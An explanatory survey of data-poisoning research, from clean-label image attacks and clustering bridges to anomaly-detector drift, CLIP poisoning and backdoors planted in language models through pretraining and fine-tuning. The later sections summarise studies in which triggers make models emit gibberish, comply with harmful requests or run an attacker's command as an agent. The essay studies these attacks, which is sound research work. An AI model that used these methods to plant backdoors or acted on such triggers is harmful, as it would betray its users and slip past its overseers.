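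Shafahi and colleagues attacked neural networks without controlling the labels, and aimed at one picture at a time. A neural network processes a picture in layers. The last layer assigns a class on the basis of a list of numbers from the layer before it, and two pictures that look quite different to a person can produce nearly the same list. Write f(x) for the list that picture x produces. The attacker takes a target t, such as a fish, and a base picture b, such as a dog, and looks for the picture x that minimises

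‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

The first term makes the new picture resemble the fish in the network's last layer, which is known as a feature collision. The second keeps it looking like the dog to a person, and β sets the weight of this second term. An annotator labels the result "dog". When the network learns to label it a dog, it tends to label the fish a dog as well, because the two pictures are close together in that layer.

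In the first experiment, the researchers took a network already trained on a large image collection and retrained only its last layer, on 900 pictures of dogs and 900 of fish. Adding one poisoned picture was enough to make the network misclassify a chosen test picture. They repeated the attack with each of 1,099 test pictures as the target, and it worked every time, while overall accuracy fell by an average of only 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%. They acknowledge that the conditions were favourable. The last layer had more adjustable weights (2,048) than training pictures (1,801), so it could fit every picture, including the poisoned one.

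One poisoned picture no longer worked when all the layers were retrained, because the earlier layers adjusted and the network learned to tell the poison from the target. Fifty poisoned pictures, each containing a faint copy of the target, got a bird classified as a dog about 60% of the time. This network still started from pretrained weights. *MetaPoison* (2020) reports the first successful clean-label attack on networks trained from scratch.

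The attacker never alters the target itself. This distinguishes the attack from evasion and from a backdoor, which needs a trigger in the input.

### Random flips and hidden damage

Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, compared label flipping with a simple backdoor. They used 8,000 training and 2,000 test images from MNIST, and the same numbers from Fashion-MNIST, which has pictures of clothing in the same format. They trained two linear classifiers and a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. The flips were random, both in which images they affected and in which wrong label each received. With 20% of labels flipped, accuracy on clean test images changed as follows:

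| Classifier | MNIST, clean | MNIST, 20% flipped | Fashion-MNIST, clean | Fashion-MNIST, 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 90.05% | 83.00% | 82.95% | 77.95% |
| Linear support vector machine | 84.00% | 79.05% | 76.65% | 70.65% |
| Random forest | 94.75% | 94.00% | 84.55% | 84.35% |

To create the backdoor, Khan and Abusaqer put a small white square on some training images and relabelled those images as one class. The trained models assigned that class to between 96.67% and 100% of test images with the square. Accuracy on clean images usually fell by less than one percentage point, and never by more than 3.3. They conclude that ordinary accuracy tests reveal label flipping but can miss a backdoor.

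This holds for the linear classifiers, but for the random forest, label flipping was nearly as hard to see as the backdoor. At an accuracy of about 84%, a test set of 2,000 images has a sampling error of roughly 0.8 percentage points, which is larger than any of the forest's losses on Fashion-MNIST. The study also used a single random seed, so small differences between conditions mean little. For example, the support vector machine lost more accuracy on Fashion-MNIST with 10% of labels flipped than with 20%.

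Both attacks changed labels, and Khan and Abusaqer leave clean-label attacks to future work, so their comparison doesn't show how much an attacker gains from controlling labels. Their flips also resemble the random noise of learning theory more than its worst-case adversary. In the 2012 experiment, one carefully designed image among 101 raised the error rate by at least ten percentage points, more than flipping a fifth of the labels did in Khan and Abusaqer's tests. The 2012 training sets were far smaller, so the two figures don't directly measure the benefit of careful design.

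### What counts as clean

Researchers have used "clean-label" for at least two requirements. Shafahi and colleagues require that an expert would agree with the label. *MetaPoison* adds that the picture should appear unmodified, and Cinà and colleagues also speak of imperceptible changes. A picture can meet the first requirement and fail the second, as in Qiu's example of a handwritten 0 covered in visible noise that a person would still read as a 0.

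Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, tested whether such attacks were as clean as claimed. They rebuilt four published attacks on image classifiers, two of them backdoors, and ran 100 trials of each. Some of the poisoned pictures were visibly distorted, including a cat that feature collision had made unrecognisable. When they limited the change in each pixel value to at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, the success rate of feature collision fell from 92% to 7%, and that of the clean-label backdoor attack fell from 86% to 10%. Another attack, convex polytope, which surrounds the target with several poisoned pictures in the network's internal representation, fell only from 88% to 80%.

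A picture that exceeds the pixel limit may look modified but still have the right label. The unrecognisable cat is a more serious problem, because an honest annotator would have no reason to label it a cat, and without that label the attack is not clean-label. It is better to define "clean-label" by who controls the labels, and to report separately how visible the changes are. Under that definition, the dictionary emails are clean-label poisoning, even though anyone who opened one would notice something odd.

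Survey classifications can also be unreliable. Qiu lists Biggio and colleagues' 2012 attack on support vector machines as clean-label, although they say that their attacker controls the labels. Qiu also puts an attack on SpamBayes under label flipping, but describes its emails as attack emails labeled as spam.

Qiu proposes a stricter category, the "clean sample". The attacker must have no control over labelling, people must agree with the label, and the example must contain no information taken from a particular target. Shafahi and colleagues' pictures fail the last condition because they contain faint copies of the bird. Qiu gives an example of an attack that meets all three conditions, which changes only the order in which training uses the examples. But this requires control over the training procedure, and it is doubtful whether that counts as control over data.

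The benchmark also showed that a targeted attack can fail when its target image is altered. When Schwarzschild and colleagues flipped the target image horizontally, feature collision succeeded only 7% of the time. An attacker who wanted a system to overlook a certain car would therefore need to know in advance exactly how the car would appear in the picture.

### One per cent of what?

Papers usually describe the size of an attack as a percentage of the training data. For the four-example classifier this works well. Ten copies of every example, including the poisoned one, would give the same class means and the same threshold. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that it does not work for neural networks. They kept the poisoned share at 1% and varied the size of the dataset:

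| Attack | 5 poisoned of 500 | 50 poisoned of 5,000 | 500 poisoned of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 46% | 63% | 78% |
| Convex polytope | 100% | 88% | 26% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 6% | 10% | 92% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 26% | 50% | 53% |

On the smallest dataset, convex polytope always succeeded and the clean-label backdoor almost never did, while on the largest, the backdoor succeeded far more often. Someone who compared the two attacks "at 1%" could therefore conclude that either one is stronger, depending on the dataset. The table doesn't compare the attacks fairly, because each ran in a setting close to the one in its original paper. But when Schwarzschild and colleagues repeated the experiment with all four attacks in the same setting, the success rates again followed no common trend.

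The percentage of poisoned examples can also refer to either the whole dataset or a single class. In one of their standard tests, the attacker alters 25 of 2,500 pictures, which is 1% of the dataset but 10% of the 250 pictures in the class they come from. In a dataset with 1,000 classes of equal size, altering 10% of one class would affect only 0.01% of the whole. A useful description of an attack therefore gives the number of poisoned examples, the size of the dataset and the classes involved.

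### When the label is a number

In regression, the model predicts a quantity instead of a class. Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020) note in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* that most poisoning research has focused on classification, although regression is used to help set doses of medicine and manage power supplies. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) describe their work in *Manipulating Machine Learning* as the first systematic study of poisoning in linear regression. They used data on health care, loans and house prices.

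The restaurant's delivery times become labels if it also records how far each order travelled. If deliveries of 1, 2 and 3 kilometres took 5, 10 and 15 minutes, fitting a line y = bx by least squares gives b = Σxᵢyᵢ / Σxᵢ² = 70/14 = 5 minutes per kilometre. An attacker who changes the 15 to 22 raises b to 6.5, which increases the predicted time for a 4-kilometre delivery from 20 minutes to 26. Adding the same 7 minutes to the shortest delivery would raise b only to 5.5, because longer deliveries have more influence on the slope.

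An attacker who changes a numerical label has to decide how far to move it, because there is no opposite label to flip it to. It is also harder to say when a numerical label is clean. An honest checker could accept a label of 22 minutes for a 3-kilometre delivery, since the trip might really take that long on a bad evening. Targeted and availability attacks on regression also need a measure of how wrong a prediction is, since being off by a few seconds hardly counts as an error.

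## Unsupervised learning: clustering and anomaly detection

Unlike regression, unsupervised learning gives researchers no labels to compare predictions with. NIST's definition still applies, because an adversary can control part of a dataset whether or not it has labels. But much of the vocabulary from supervised learning does not carry over. Label flipping is impossible without labels, and "clean-label" would describe every attack. The attacker can only add, alter or remove examples.

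Definitions that mention errors are harder to apply to clustering. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (Ramirez, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes data poisoning as tampering with training data that lowers a model's overall accuracy in use. The survey limits its scope to classifiers, yet it has a section on attacks against clustering. A clustering has no accuracy in this sense without external labels, so either these attacks are not poisoning or the definition needs another measure of damage. *Is Data Clustering in Adversarial Settings Secure?* (Biggio, Pillai and colleagues, 2013) proposed such a measure.

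### Clustering without a test stage

Biggio and colleagues treat a clustering algorithm as a function f that takes a dataset D and returns a grouping C = f(D). A spam filter learns from some emails and then classifies others, but a clustering algorithm groups the same samples it learns from. The attacker therefore has no trained model to evade with a disguised input. Any sample the attacker submits joins the data that determine the groups, including the sample's own group. Biggio and colleagues conclude that attacks on clustering can only be causative, though they allow in a footnote that an attempt to learn about the algorithm itself, perhaps without manipulating any data, might count as exploratory.

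This is true of clustering in the strict sense, but an analyst who keeps the groups and assigns new programs to the nearest one has in effect built a classifier, which attackers can try to evade.

The attacker's goals also need new definitions, because clustering has no malicious or legitimate class. Biggio and colleagues redefine an integrity violation as changing the grouping of particular samples while limiting changes to the rest, and an availability violation as making the clustering result as bad as possible.

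Calling a grouping "bad" requires a standard, and they use the grouping the algorithm would have produced without the attack. This measures change rather than harm, so if the attacker's samples happened to improve a poor grouping, the improvement would still count as damage.

### The distance between two clusterings

In its simplest form, single-linkage clustering puts two points in the same cluster if they are closer than a chosen threshold, or if a chain of points with gaps shorter than the threshold connects them. With a threshold of 3.5, it divides the numbers 0, 1, 2, 8, 9 and 10 into the clusters {0, 1, 2} and {8, 9, 10}. If an attacker adds a point at 5, which is 3 away from both 2 and 8, all seven points form one cluster. Biggio and colleagues call such a point a bridge, and credit the idea to earlier work by Dutrisac and Skillicorn.

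To measure the damage, they write a clustering as a table Y with a row for each sample and a column for each cluster, and put a 1 where the sample belongs to the cluster. Comparing two such tables directly would not work, because the numbering of the clusters is arbitrary. The product YYᵀ avoids this problem. It has a row and a column for every sample, with a 1 wherever two samples share a cluster. The distance between two clusterings is

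d(Y, Y′) = ‖YYᵀ − Y′Y′ᵀ‖

where the bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In the example, the attack puts each of 0, 1 and 2 together with each of 8, 9 and 10. That makes nine new pairs, and each pair occupies two entries, so 18 entries change from 0 to 1. The distance is √18, or about 4.24. Biggio and colleagues write that the distance "counts" such disagreements, but strictly it is the square root of the count.

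They define a poisoning attack on clustering as the solution to this problem:

maximise over A′: d(C, f_D(D ∪ A′))

subject to: A′ contains at most m points, each within fixed limits

Here A′ is the set of points the attacker adds, and f_D is the clustering of the enlarged dataset, restricted to the original samples. With this restriction, the attacker scores only by changing how the original samples are clustered. Adding a point at 20, for example, would score zero, because the point would form its own cluster and leave the clustering of the other six unchanged.

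Limits on where the attacker can place each point also matter. Biggio and colleagues suggest that algorithms based on averages, such as k-means, might resist poisoning better than single linkage does. When k-means has to find two clusters, it assigns each point to the nearer of two cluster means. If the attacker adds a point at 5, it joins one of the two groups, and the original six points stay in the same clusters. But a point at 100 ends up alone in one cluster, with the original six together in the other, which again gives a distance of 4.24. Single linkage would put the point at 100 in its own cluster without merging the original groups. In this example, k-means is the safer algorithm only if the attacker's points have to stay within the range of the clean data, as Biggio and colleagues propose.

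### Bridges in artificial data, malware and digits

Biggio and colleagues attacked single-linkage clustering because security researchers often use it. They assumed the attacker had perfect knowledge of the data and the algorithm. Finding the best set of points to add would have taken too long, so the attacker added one point at a time, each on a bridge between two clusters.

Biggio and colleagues assumed that, after each addition, the algorithm would choose whichever number of clusters gave the result closest to the clean grouping. No real algorithm could do this, since it would need the clean grouping for comparison. They made the assumption in the defender's favour, so that the results would show the least damage the attack could do.

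The malware data came from 1,000 programs collected in March 2010, each described by six features of its web traffic, such as the average length of the addresses it requested. The digits were MNIST images of 0, 1 and 6. The table gives averages over five runs for a version of the attack that also considers bridges that need more than one point.

| Data | Clean clusters | Points added | Pieces of the most fragmented original cluster | Most original clusters mixed in one final cluster |
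|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial (80 points) | 4 | 20 (20% of the total) | 3.85 | 1.22 |
| Malware (475 programs) | About 9 | 25 (5%) | 2.76 | 1.12 |
| Digits (990 images) | 3 | 10 (1%) | 33.9 | 1.02 |

Points placed at random did some damage to the clustering of the artificial data but none to that of the malware or the digits, where the algorithm put each random point in its own cluster. Careful placement mattered most for the digits. An attacker who controlled only 0.2% of the data, or two images, raised the number of clusters from 3 to 100, the most the experiment allowed.

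An example helps explain why bridges, which join clusters, mostly broke them up. Suppose that the clean groups are {0, 1, 2} and {8, 11, 14}, and the attacker again adds a 5. The gaps from 2 to 5 and from 5 to 8 are both 3, the same as the gaps within the second group. Any threshold low enough to keep the groups apart therefore also splits 8, 11 and 14 into single points. Merging everything gives a distance of 4.24 from the clean grouping, while splitting the second group gives √6, or about 2.45, so an algorithm that stays as close as possible to the clean grouping will split the group. With the tighter groups {0, 1, 2} and {8, 9, 10}, lowering the threshold to 2 would undo the attack.

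The digits also show how much the apparent damage depends on the measure. The final clusters were almost pure, meaning nearly all contained only one kind of digit. Someone who had the true labels and checked only for mixed clusters would find little wrong, but an analyst who expected three groups and got a hundred would see a serious problem.

Biggio and colleagues warn that their results do not carry over directly to other clustering algorithms. Ramirez and colleagues nevertheless write that the approach generalises well among clustering models. Mohus and Li (2023) are more cautious in *Adversarial Robustness in Unsupervised Machine Learning*, a review of 86 papers, only ten of them on clustering. They note that most of the attacks target specific clustering methods. Some of the later attacks they describe add or remove nodes and links in a network that the clustering algorithm divides into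 communities. Another uses a genetic algorithm, which tries many variations and builds on the best, to alter existing samples, so the attacker needs to see only which samples end up in which clusters.

### Obfuscation, evasion or poisoning?

In an obfuscation attack, the attacker already has some samples, such as a new piece of malware, and wants to hide them in an existing cluster. Biggio and colleagues write this as

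minimise over A′: d(Cᵗ, f(D ∪ A′))

subject to: no sample moves further than d_max

where A′ now contains the altered samples and Cᵗ is the grouping the attacker wants. That grouping has to leave the original samples as they were. The limit d_max reflects the fact that malware still has to work after its author has disguised it.

Suppose the attacker's sample is at 20 and the other points are again {0, 1, 2} and {8, 9, 10}, with the threshold at 3.5. The sample forms its own cluster. If the attacker moves it to 12.5, it is 2.5 from the point at 10 and joins the second group, while the six original points stay grouped as they were. The clustering's distance from the attacker's target falls from 2.45 to zero. The sample has to move by more than 6.5 to join the group, so a d_max of 6 would prevent the attack.

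Biggio and colleagues added 100 images of the digit 3, altered to hide them among the 6s. They measured each alteration as the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, which had 784 pixels, each on a scale from 0 to 1. At a limit of roughly 3 to 4, the attack succeeded and the altered images still looked much like 3s. Above 4, some of the 3s separated from the 6s again, because the few altered images that had connected them to the 6s at the lower limit had moved too far. Biggio and colleagues suggest that a smarter attacker might alter only a few images and let those connect the rest.

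Biggio and his coauthors use "poisoning" only for attacks on availability and treat obfuscation as a separate kind of attack. NIST's definition covers both, because in each case the adversary controls part of the data the algorithm learns from. A year earlier, *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, which Biggio also co-wrote, had defined poisoning more broadly as a causative attack that injects specially crafted training points, whatever its goal.

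Mohus and Li call hiding samples in existing clusters "evasion", although they also use "obfuscation" once. They list it among attacks on systems in production instead of attacks on training. Their source for the attack is Biggio and colleagues, who say that clustering has no test phase. The same attack can therefore be called obfuscation, evasion or data poisoning. "Evasion" fits worst, because the altered sample is not an input to a finished model. If the attacker had moved it to 5 instead of 12.5, the sample would have merged the two groups.

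Malware clustering also shows a weakness in NIST's wording. Malware writers produced nearly every program in the collection, so adversaries control most of the data even when nobody is attacking the clustering. The definition makes sense here only if "adversary" means someone trying to influence the algorithm, not anyone with bad intentions.

### Dragging the centre of an anomaly detector

An anomaly detector learns what normal data look like and raises an alarm when something differs too much. It can do this without labels, but unlike a clustering algorithm, it has a deployment stage, in which it can miss an attack or raise a false alarm. As in supervised learning, poisoning the training data is therefore distinct from evading the trained detector.

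One simple detector stores the average of the normal data, called the centroid, and flags any new point that is more than a set radius from it. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, studied an online version, which accepts each new point that falls within the radius and then updates the average. An attacker cannot change the stored data but can send new points, and wants the detector to accept a particular point that lies outside the radius.

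Suppose a detector monitors the restaurant's delivery times. It stores 100 reports averaging 10 minutes and accepts any new report within 5 minutes of that average, so a report of 20 raises an alarm. The attacker sends a report of 15, the highest value the detector accepts. To make room for it, the detector removes a value equal to the current average, so the average rises by 5/100, to 10.05. The attacker can then send 15.05, which raises the average by another 0.05. After 100 such reports, the average is 15 and the detector accepts a report of 20.

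Kloft and Laskov prove that this is the best strategy against such a detector. They measure progress by the displacement D, the distance the centre has moved divided by the radius. After i attack points against a detector that started with n normal ones,

D = i/n if the memory has a fixed size

D ≤ ln(1 + i/n) if the detector never forgets anything

For the restaurant's detector to accept a report of 30 minutes, the centre has to move by 3, to 25. This takes 300 reports with a fixed memory and at least 1,909 with an unlimited one. Nelson and Joseph had already found in 2006 that the effort grows exponentially with the distance when the memory is unlimited. But the detector is updated so that it can adapt when normal behaviour changes, and an unlimited memory makes it adapt more and more slowly.

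Kloft and Laskov also considered other rules for removing an old point when a new one is added. Removing a random old point gives the attacker the same progress on average. When the stored point nearest to the new one was removed in simulations, the attacker's progress was still proportional to the number of points, and with many features it was faster than under the averaging rule. This rule had seemed safer because it keeps the remaining data varied.

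These results assume that the attacker sends all the traffic. If only a fraction ν of new points comes from the attacker, honest points pull the centre back. Each attack point moves it forward by 1/n of a radius, and each honest point moves it back by D/n on average. The two effects balance when ν = (1 − ν)D, so the expected displacement never exceeds ν/(1 − ν). An attacker who sends 10% of the reports can shift the restaurant's centre by only 0.11 radii, or about 33 seconds, however long the attack lasts. At 50% the limit is a full radius.

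The limit on learning under malicious noise has the same form, but applies to an error rate rather than a distance. For a fixed-memory detector, the attacker's share of the incoming data therefore matters more than the number of points. This calculation assumes that the detector keeps accepting every honest point even after the centre has moved. Kloft and Laskov drop that assumption in a further analysis, which limits how many false alarms the attack may cause.

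In the journal version of the study, Kloft and Laskov (2012) specify that the detector starts from purely innocent data and keeps its radius fixed. They point out that an attacker could also poison a self-adjusting radius.

### Hiding an attack in the variation of normal traffic

*Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) describes attacks on a detector of sudden floods of traffic in a large network. The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most. Normal traffic on the network's links rises and falls together, so a few directions describe nearly all of it. The detector raises an alarm when the residual, the part of the current traffic that those directions leave unexplained, is large.

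Two links are enough to show the attack. In four training measurements, the links carry (7, 7), (13, 13), (7, 7) and (13, 13) units of traffic. Traffic on the two links always rises and falls together, so the main direction is the diagonal. A flood that adds 4 units to the first link alone, starting from average traffic, lies 2.83 units off the diagonal. If the attacker adds 12 units of meaningless traffic, known as chaff, to the first link during the last two measurements, they become (19, 7) and (25, 13). The first link now varies much more than the second, and the main direction turns towards it. The same flood then lies only 0.92 units off the new main direction.

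The attacker in this example increases the average traffic on the first link by 60%. Rubinstein and colleagues needed a much smaller increase on data from Abilene, a US research network. They assumed that the attacker had compromised one of the network's 12 access points and added chaff for a week before the flood. The detector missed 4% of floods on clean data, about 8% when chaff increased traffic on the affected links by an average of 4%, and 24% when the increase was 10%. The most effective chaff grew with the link's normal traffic, so the attacker had to be able to observe that traffic.

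In a slower version, which they called "Boiling Frog", the attacker increased the traffic by 5% each week. After three weeks, a flood had a 50% chance of going unnoticed. Each week's poisoned traffic became part of what the detector treated as normal, as with the drifting centroid.

The 2008 paper has "evading" the detector in its title, although its text describes poisoned training data. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) has "poisoning" in its title and describes an adversary who manipulates the training data so that the detector misses later attacks. This is an attack on integrity, and Kloft and Laskov classify theirs as a "causative integrity attack". Biggio and colleagues instead reserved "poisoning" in clustering for attacks on availability. Mohus and Li classify attacks that gradually shift a cluster as evasion, although Kloft and Laskov call dragging a centroid poisoning.

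Research on anomaly detectors helped establish the term. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* states that earlier studies of poisoning covered only simple anomaly detection methods. That omits a 2008 attack that used dictionary emails to poison a supervised spam filter, though the attack went by another name.

### Training on traffic that already contains attacks

Many newer detectors use an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. An autoencoder trained on normal traffic should reconstruct normal traffic well and attacks badly, so a poor reconstruction raises an alarm. If the training data contain attacks, the network may learn to reconstruct attacks too.

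In *Robustness Evaluation of Deep Unsupervised Learning Algorithms for Intrusion Detection Systems*, Nkashama, Soltani and colleagues (2022) tested six neural-network detectors, several based on autoencoders. They added recorded attacks to the normal training traffic at rates of 0, 5, 8 and 12%. They scored each detector from 0 to 100 by F1, which combines the share of attacks the detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

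On KDDCUP, an old dataset of simulated military network traffic, the score of a detector called DAGMM fell from 93.8 to 40.7 at the highest rate, while another detector, DSEBM, fell only from 96.7 to 92.5. A detector's resistance could also vary by dataset. The score of a third detector, DUAD, barely changed on NSL-KDD, a revised version of KDDCUP (91.7 to 91.5), but fell from 67.5 to 43.7 on a newer and larger dataset.

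Nkashama and colleagues use "data poisoning" and "data contamination" as synonyms. Their experiment is closer to contamination, because nobody designed the added attacks to mislead the detector. They note that attack traffic can get into a dataset if an unnoticed intrusion is under way during recording. Their results therefore do not show how much damage a deliberate poisoner could do with the same share of the data.

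The detectors learned without labels, but the researchers needed labels to evaluate them. They used labels to separate normal traffic from attacks before mixing the two in known proportions, to set each detector's alarm threshold, and to calculate its F1 score. The owner of an unsupervised intrusion detector may have no labels, and so could not calculate the F1 score that revealed the damage in these experiments. Researchers who poison models that generate new data, such as images, cannot count missed attacks, and Mohus and Li report that these researchers often measure output quality instead.

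## Semi-supervised, self-supervised and language-model training

Many current systems fall between supervised learning, which uses labels, and unsupervised learning, which does not. Semi-supervised systems train on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones, while self-supervised systems compute the labels from the data. A chatbot is usually trained in several stages, only some of which use labels from people. It is often hard to say who controls the labels in these systems.

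### Guessed labels

Semi-supervised learning trains a model on a small labelled dataset and a large unlabelled one. It suits tasks where examples are cheap to collect but expensive to label. In the leading methods, the model predicts a label for each unlabelled example and trains on that prediction much as if a person had supplied it.

Carlini (2021), in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, showed that an attacker who changes only the unlabelled data can make the model assign a chosen picture to a chosen class. The attacker adds the picture along with a series of intermediate pictures that gradually turn an example of that class into the chosen picture. Without the intermediate pictures, the model would probably label it correctly.

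The same thing can happen with numbers. Suppose that numbers above 5 belong to class B, that the labelled data are 0 (A) and 10 (B), and that the unlabelled data are 1, 2, 8 and 9. The algorithm repeatedly finds the unlabelled number closest to a labelled one and copies the label. This gives A to 1 and 2, and B to 8 and 9. If the attacker adds only a 6, it correctly gets a B from the 8. If the attacker adds 3, 4, 5 and 6, each is 1 away from the number before it, so the label A spreads from 2 to 6. The 6 gets its label from 5 because 5 is closer than 8.

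Carlini made the intermediate pictures by blending x′, a labelled picture of the class the attacker wants, with the target x\*. Each blend is (1 − α)x′ + αx\*, with α running from 0 to 1. Carlini credits the idea to the bridge points used in attacks on clustering. In one training run, the model assigned the attacker's class to the picture at α = 0 after ten passes through the data, and to the target after 80.

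Across three image datasets and three recent training methods, the attack succeeded in 67% of trials when the poisoned pictures made up 0.1% of the unlabelled data, and in 91% at 0.5%. Each combination had only eight trials. In a larger series of 1,600 shortened runs, the attack succeeded 51% of the time, ranging from 25% when the attacker's target class was "horse" to 85% for some other classes. These results required the attacker to know at least one of the labelled pictures. Without that knowledge, about half the attacks succeeded when 1% of the unlabelled data was poisoned.

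Carlini contrasts the 0.1% with the 1% that clean-label attacks on supervised learning had needed, but the 0.1% is a share of the unlabelled data and the 1% is a share of the labelled data. In some of the tests on the CIFAR-10 dataset, only 40 of the 50,000 pictures kept their labels, so the poisoned 0.1%, about 50 pictures, outnumbered the labelled ones.

The attack has features of both older categories. The attacker adds unlabelled points, as in an attack on clustering, to get one chosen input misclassified, as in targeted poisoning of a classifier. The attack counts as clean-label, since the attacker supplies no labels, but it works because the model gives some of the poisoned examples the wrong label.

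### Labels computed from the data

In self-supervised learning, the training algorithm computes the labels. A language model, for example, learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. The sentence "The shop opens at nine" provides several training examples. One has "The shop" as its features and "opens" as its label, and another has "The shop opens at" as its features and "nine" as its label. For a text with tokens w₁, w₂ and so on, training minimises

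−Σ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. This has the same form as the total error in supervised learning, with the preceding tokens as xᵢ and the next token as yᵢ. Nobody has labelled anything, but whoever wrote the text has in effect written all the labels.

An attacker who gets a document into the training data therefore controls both features and labels. The labels are still correct, because each one is the word that actually comes next in the document. If the attacker writes falsely that a shop opens at midnight, "midnight" is still the correct label for the words before it. Every such document is therefore clean-label if the term means that the labels are correct, but not if it means that the attacker doesn't control them.

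The term "clean-label" makes more sense for models trained on pictures with captions, because a caption can fail to match its picture. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) uses it for an attack that alters a picture but keeps its caption, which already mentions what the attacker wants the model to recognize. *CleanCLIP* (2023) calls an attack "label-consistent" if the caption stays the same. Under both usages, the attacker may have written the caption, and on the web the same person often posts the picture and the caption. It is clearer to state separately who wrote the captions and whether they match the pictures.

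### Three pictures in three million

OpenAI's CLIP model learns from captioned pictures. One network turns each picture into a list of numbers, and another turns each caption into a list of the same length. Training makes the two lists similar when the picture and caption belong together and dissimilar when they don't. To classify a new picture, the model compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest.

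Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, attacked models of this type by adding copies of a target picture with captions that described something else. This resembles adding a mislabelled example in supervised learning, but it gives the attacker less control. Training can bring the picture and a false caption closer together by changing the image encoder f, the text encoder g, or both, but the attack works only if f changes. They therefore paired the picture with many different captions, because changing the representation of one picture is easier than changing those of all the captions.

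With three poisoned examples in a dataset of 3 million, the model put the target picture in the attacker's chosen class, one of 1,000, 40% of the time. With 15 poisoned examples in a dataset of 15 million, the attack succeeded 20% of the time. Planting a backdoor triggered by a small patch took 300 poisoned examples, or 0.01% of the smaller dataset, and the backdoor worked 50% of the time.

They then kept the number of poisoned examples at 300 and varied the size of the dataset from 50,000 to 3 million. The poisoned share fell from 0.6% to 0.01%, but the backdoor's strength hardly changed. With only 75 poisoned examples, the backdoor weakened once the dataset reached 2 million. To save computing time, they measured strength indirectly in this experiment, by how similar the model's outputs were for two pictures with the patch.

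### 250 documents

A large language model first learns from a vast collection of text, mostly from the web, in a stage called pretraining. Earlier studies of pretraining poisoning assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of this text, such as 0.1%. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) argue that this assumption becomes unrealistic for large models, because developers train them on more text and the attacker would have to control more of it. For the largest model in their study, 0.1% would have meant about 155,000 documents of the length they used.

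They fixed the number of poisoned documents instead. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave each one 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase and gibberish. The attack counted as a success if the finished model produced gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it.

The attack failed with 100 documents, but 250 were enough for it to work equally well at every model size. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the standard training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

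Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later and much smaller stage of training that adapts a model to a task. In one test, they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. In another, they trained a Llama model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, and fitted a formula to the results:

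success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

In this formula, n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. For a success rate of 80%, it gives a β of about 30 when n is 1,000 and about 34 when n is 100,000. This small increase shows why the paper calls the number "near-constant" rather than constant, though it cautions that other formulas could also fit the data.

The figure of 250 depends on the set-up. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, lowering the learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the model, raised the number of examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. Further training on clean data weakened the backdoors, and fine-tuning that directly taught the opposite behaviour nearly eliminated one of them. Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the result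 does not prove that 250 documents could teach a much larger model to steal data.

A later experiment suggests that complicated behaviour may take more poisoned data. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a backdoor that makes an AI agent run an attacker's command on the user's computer. They poisoned only the pretraining corpus of 100 billion tokens, then trained the models further on clean data. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, their largest model, with 4 billion parameters, ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts with one type of trigger, but on only 10.5% with another. The attack still worked occasionally at 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, which is slightly more than the 250 documents contained. Because the corpus size was fixed, the number of poisoned documents and their share fell together, so the experiment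 cannot show which mattered.

Hu and colleagues also compared poisoned documents that showed the behaviour in sample conversations with ones that only stated, in ordinary prose, that the trigger calls for the command. The prose statements usually worked better. An attack on a language model therefore doesn't need examples that pair an input with a bad response, as mislabelled examples do in supervised learning.

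### When the percentage matters

A model that only counts words can show how a fixed number of poisoned documents could be enough. Suppose "nine" follows "the shop opens at" 98 times in the clean text, and the attacker adds two documents in which "midnight" follows that phrase. The model gives "midnight" a probability of 2%. With ten times as much clean text, this falls to 0.2%. But if the attacker uses a phrase that appears nowhere else, the attacker's documents are the only evidence of what comes next, however much clean text there is. Neural networks do more than count, so this is only an analogy, but it suggests that the percentage of poisoned documents should matter when the clean data contain text that contradicts them. Two studies of attacks without triggers are consistent with this.

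*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested poisoned text that favours one of two rivals, both of which also appear in clean text. A 65-million-parameter model favoured the attacker's choice 55.3% of the time without poison. The rate rose to 58.3% when poison made up 0.001% of the tokens, 64.8% at 0.01% and 73.9% at 0.1%. Instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow requests, removed about 60% of the effect at this size and over 85% in models with 709 million parameters or more. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend for backdoors, which survived better in larger models, so results about triggers may not carry over to general opinions.

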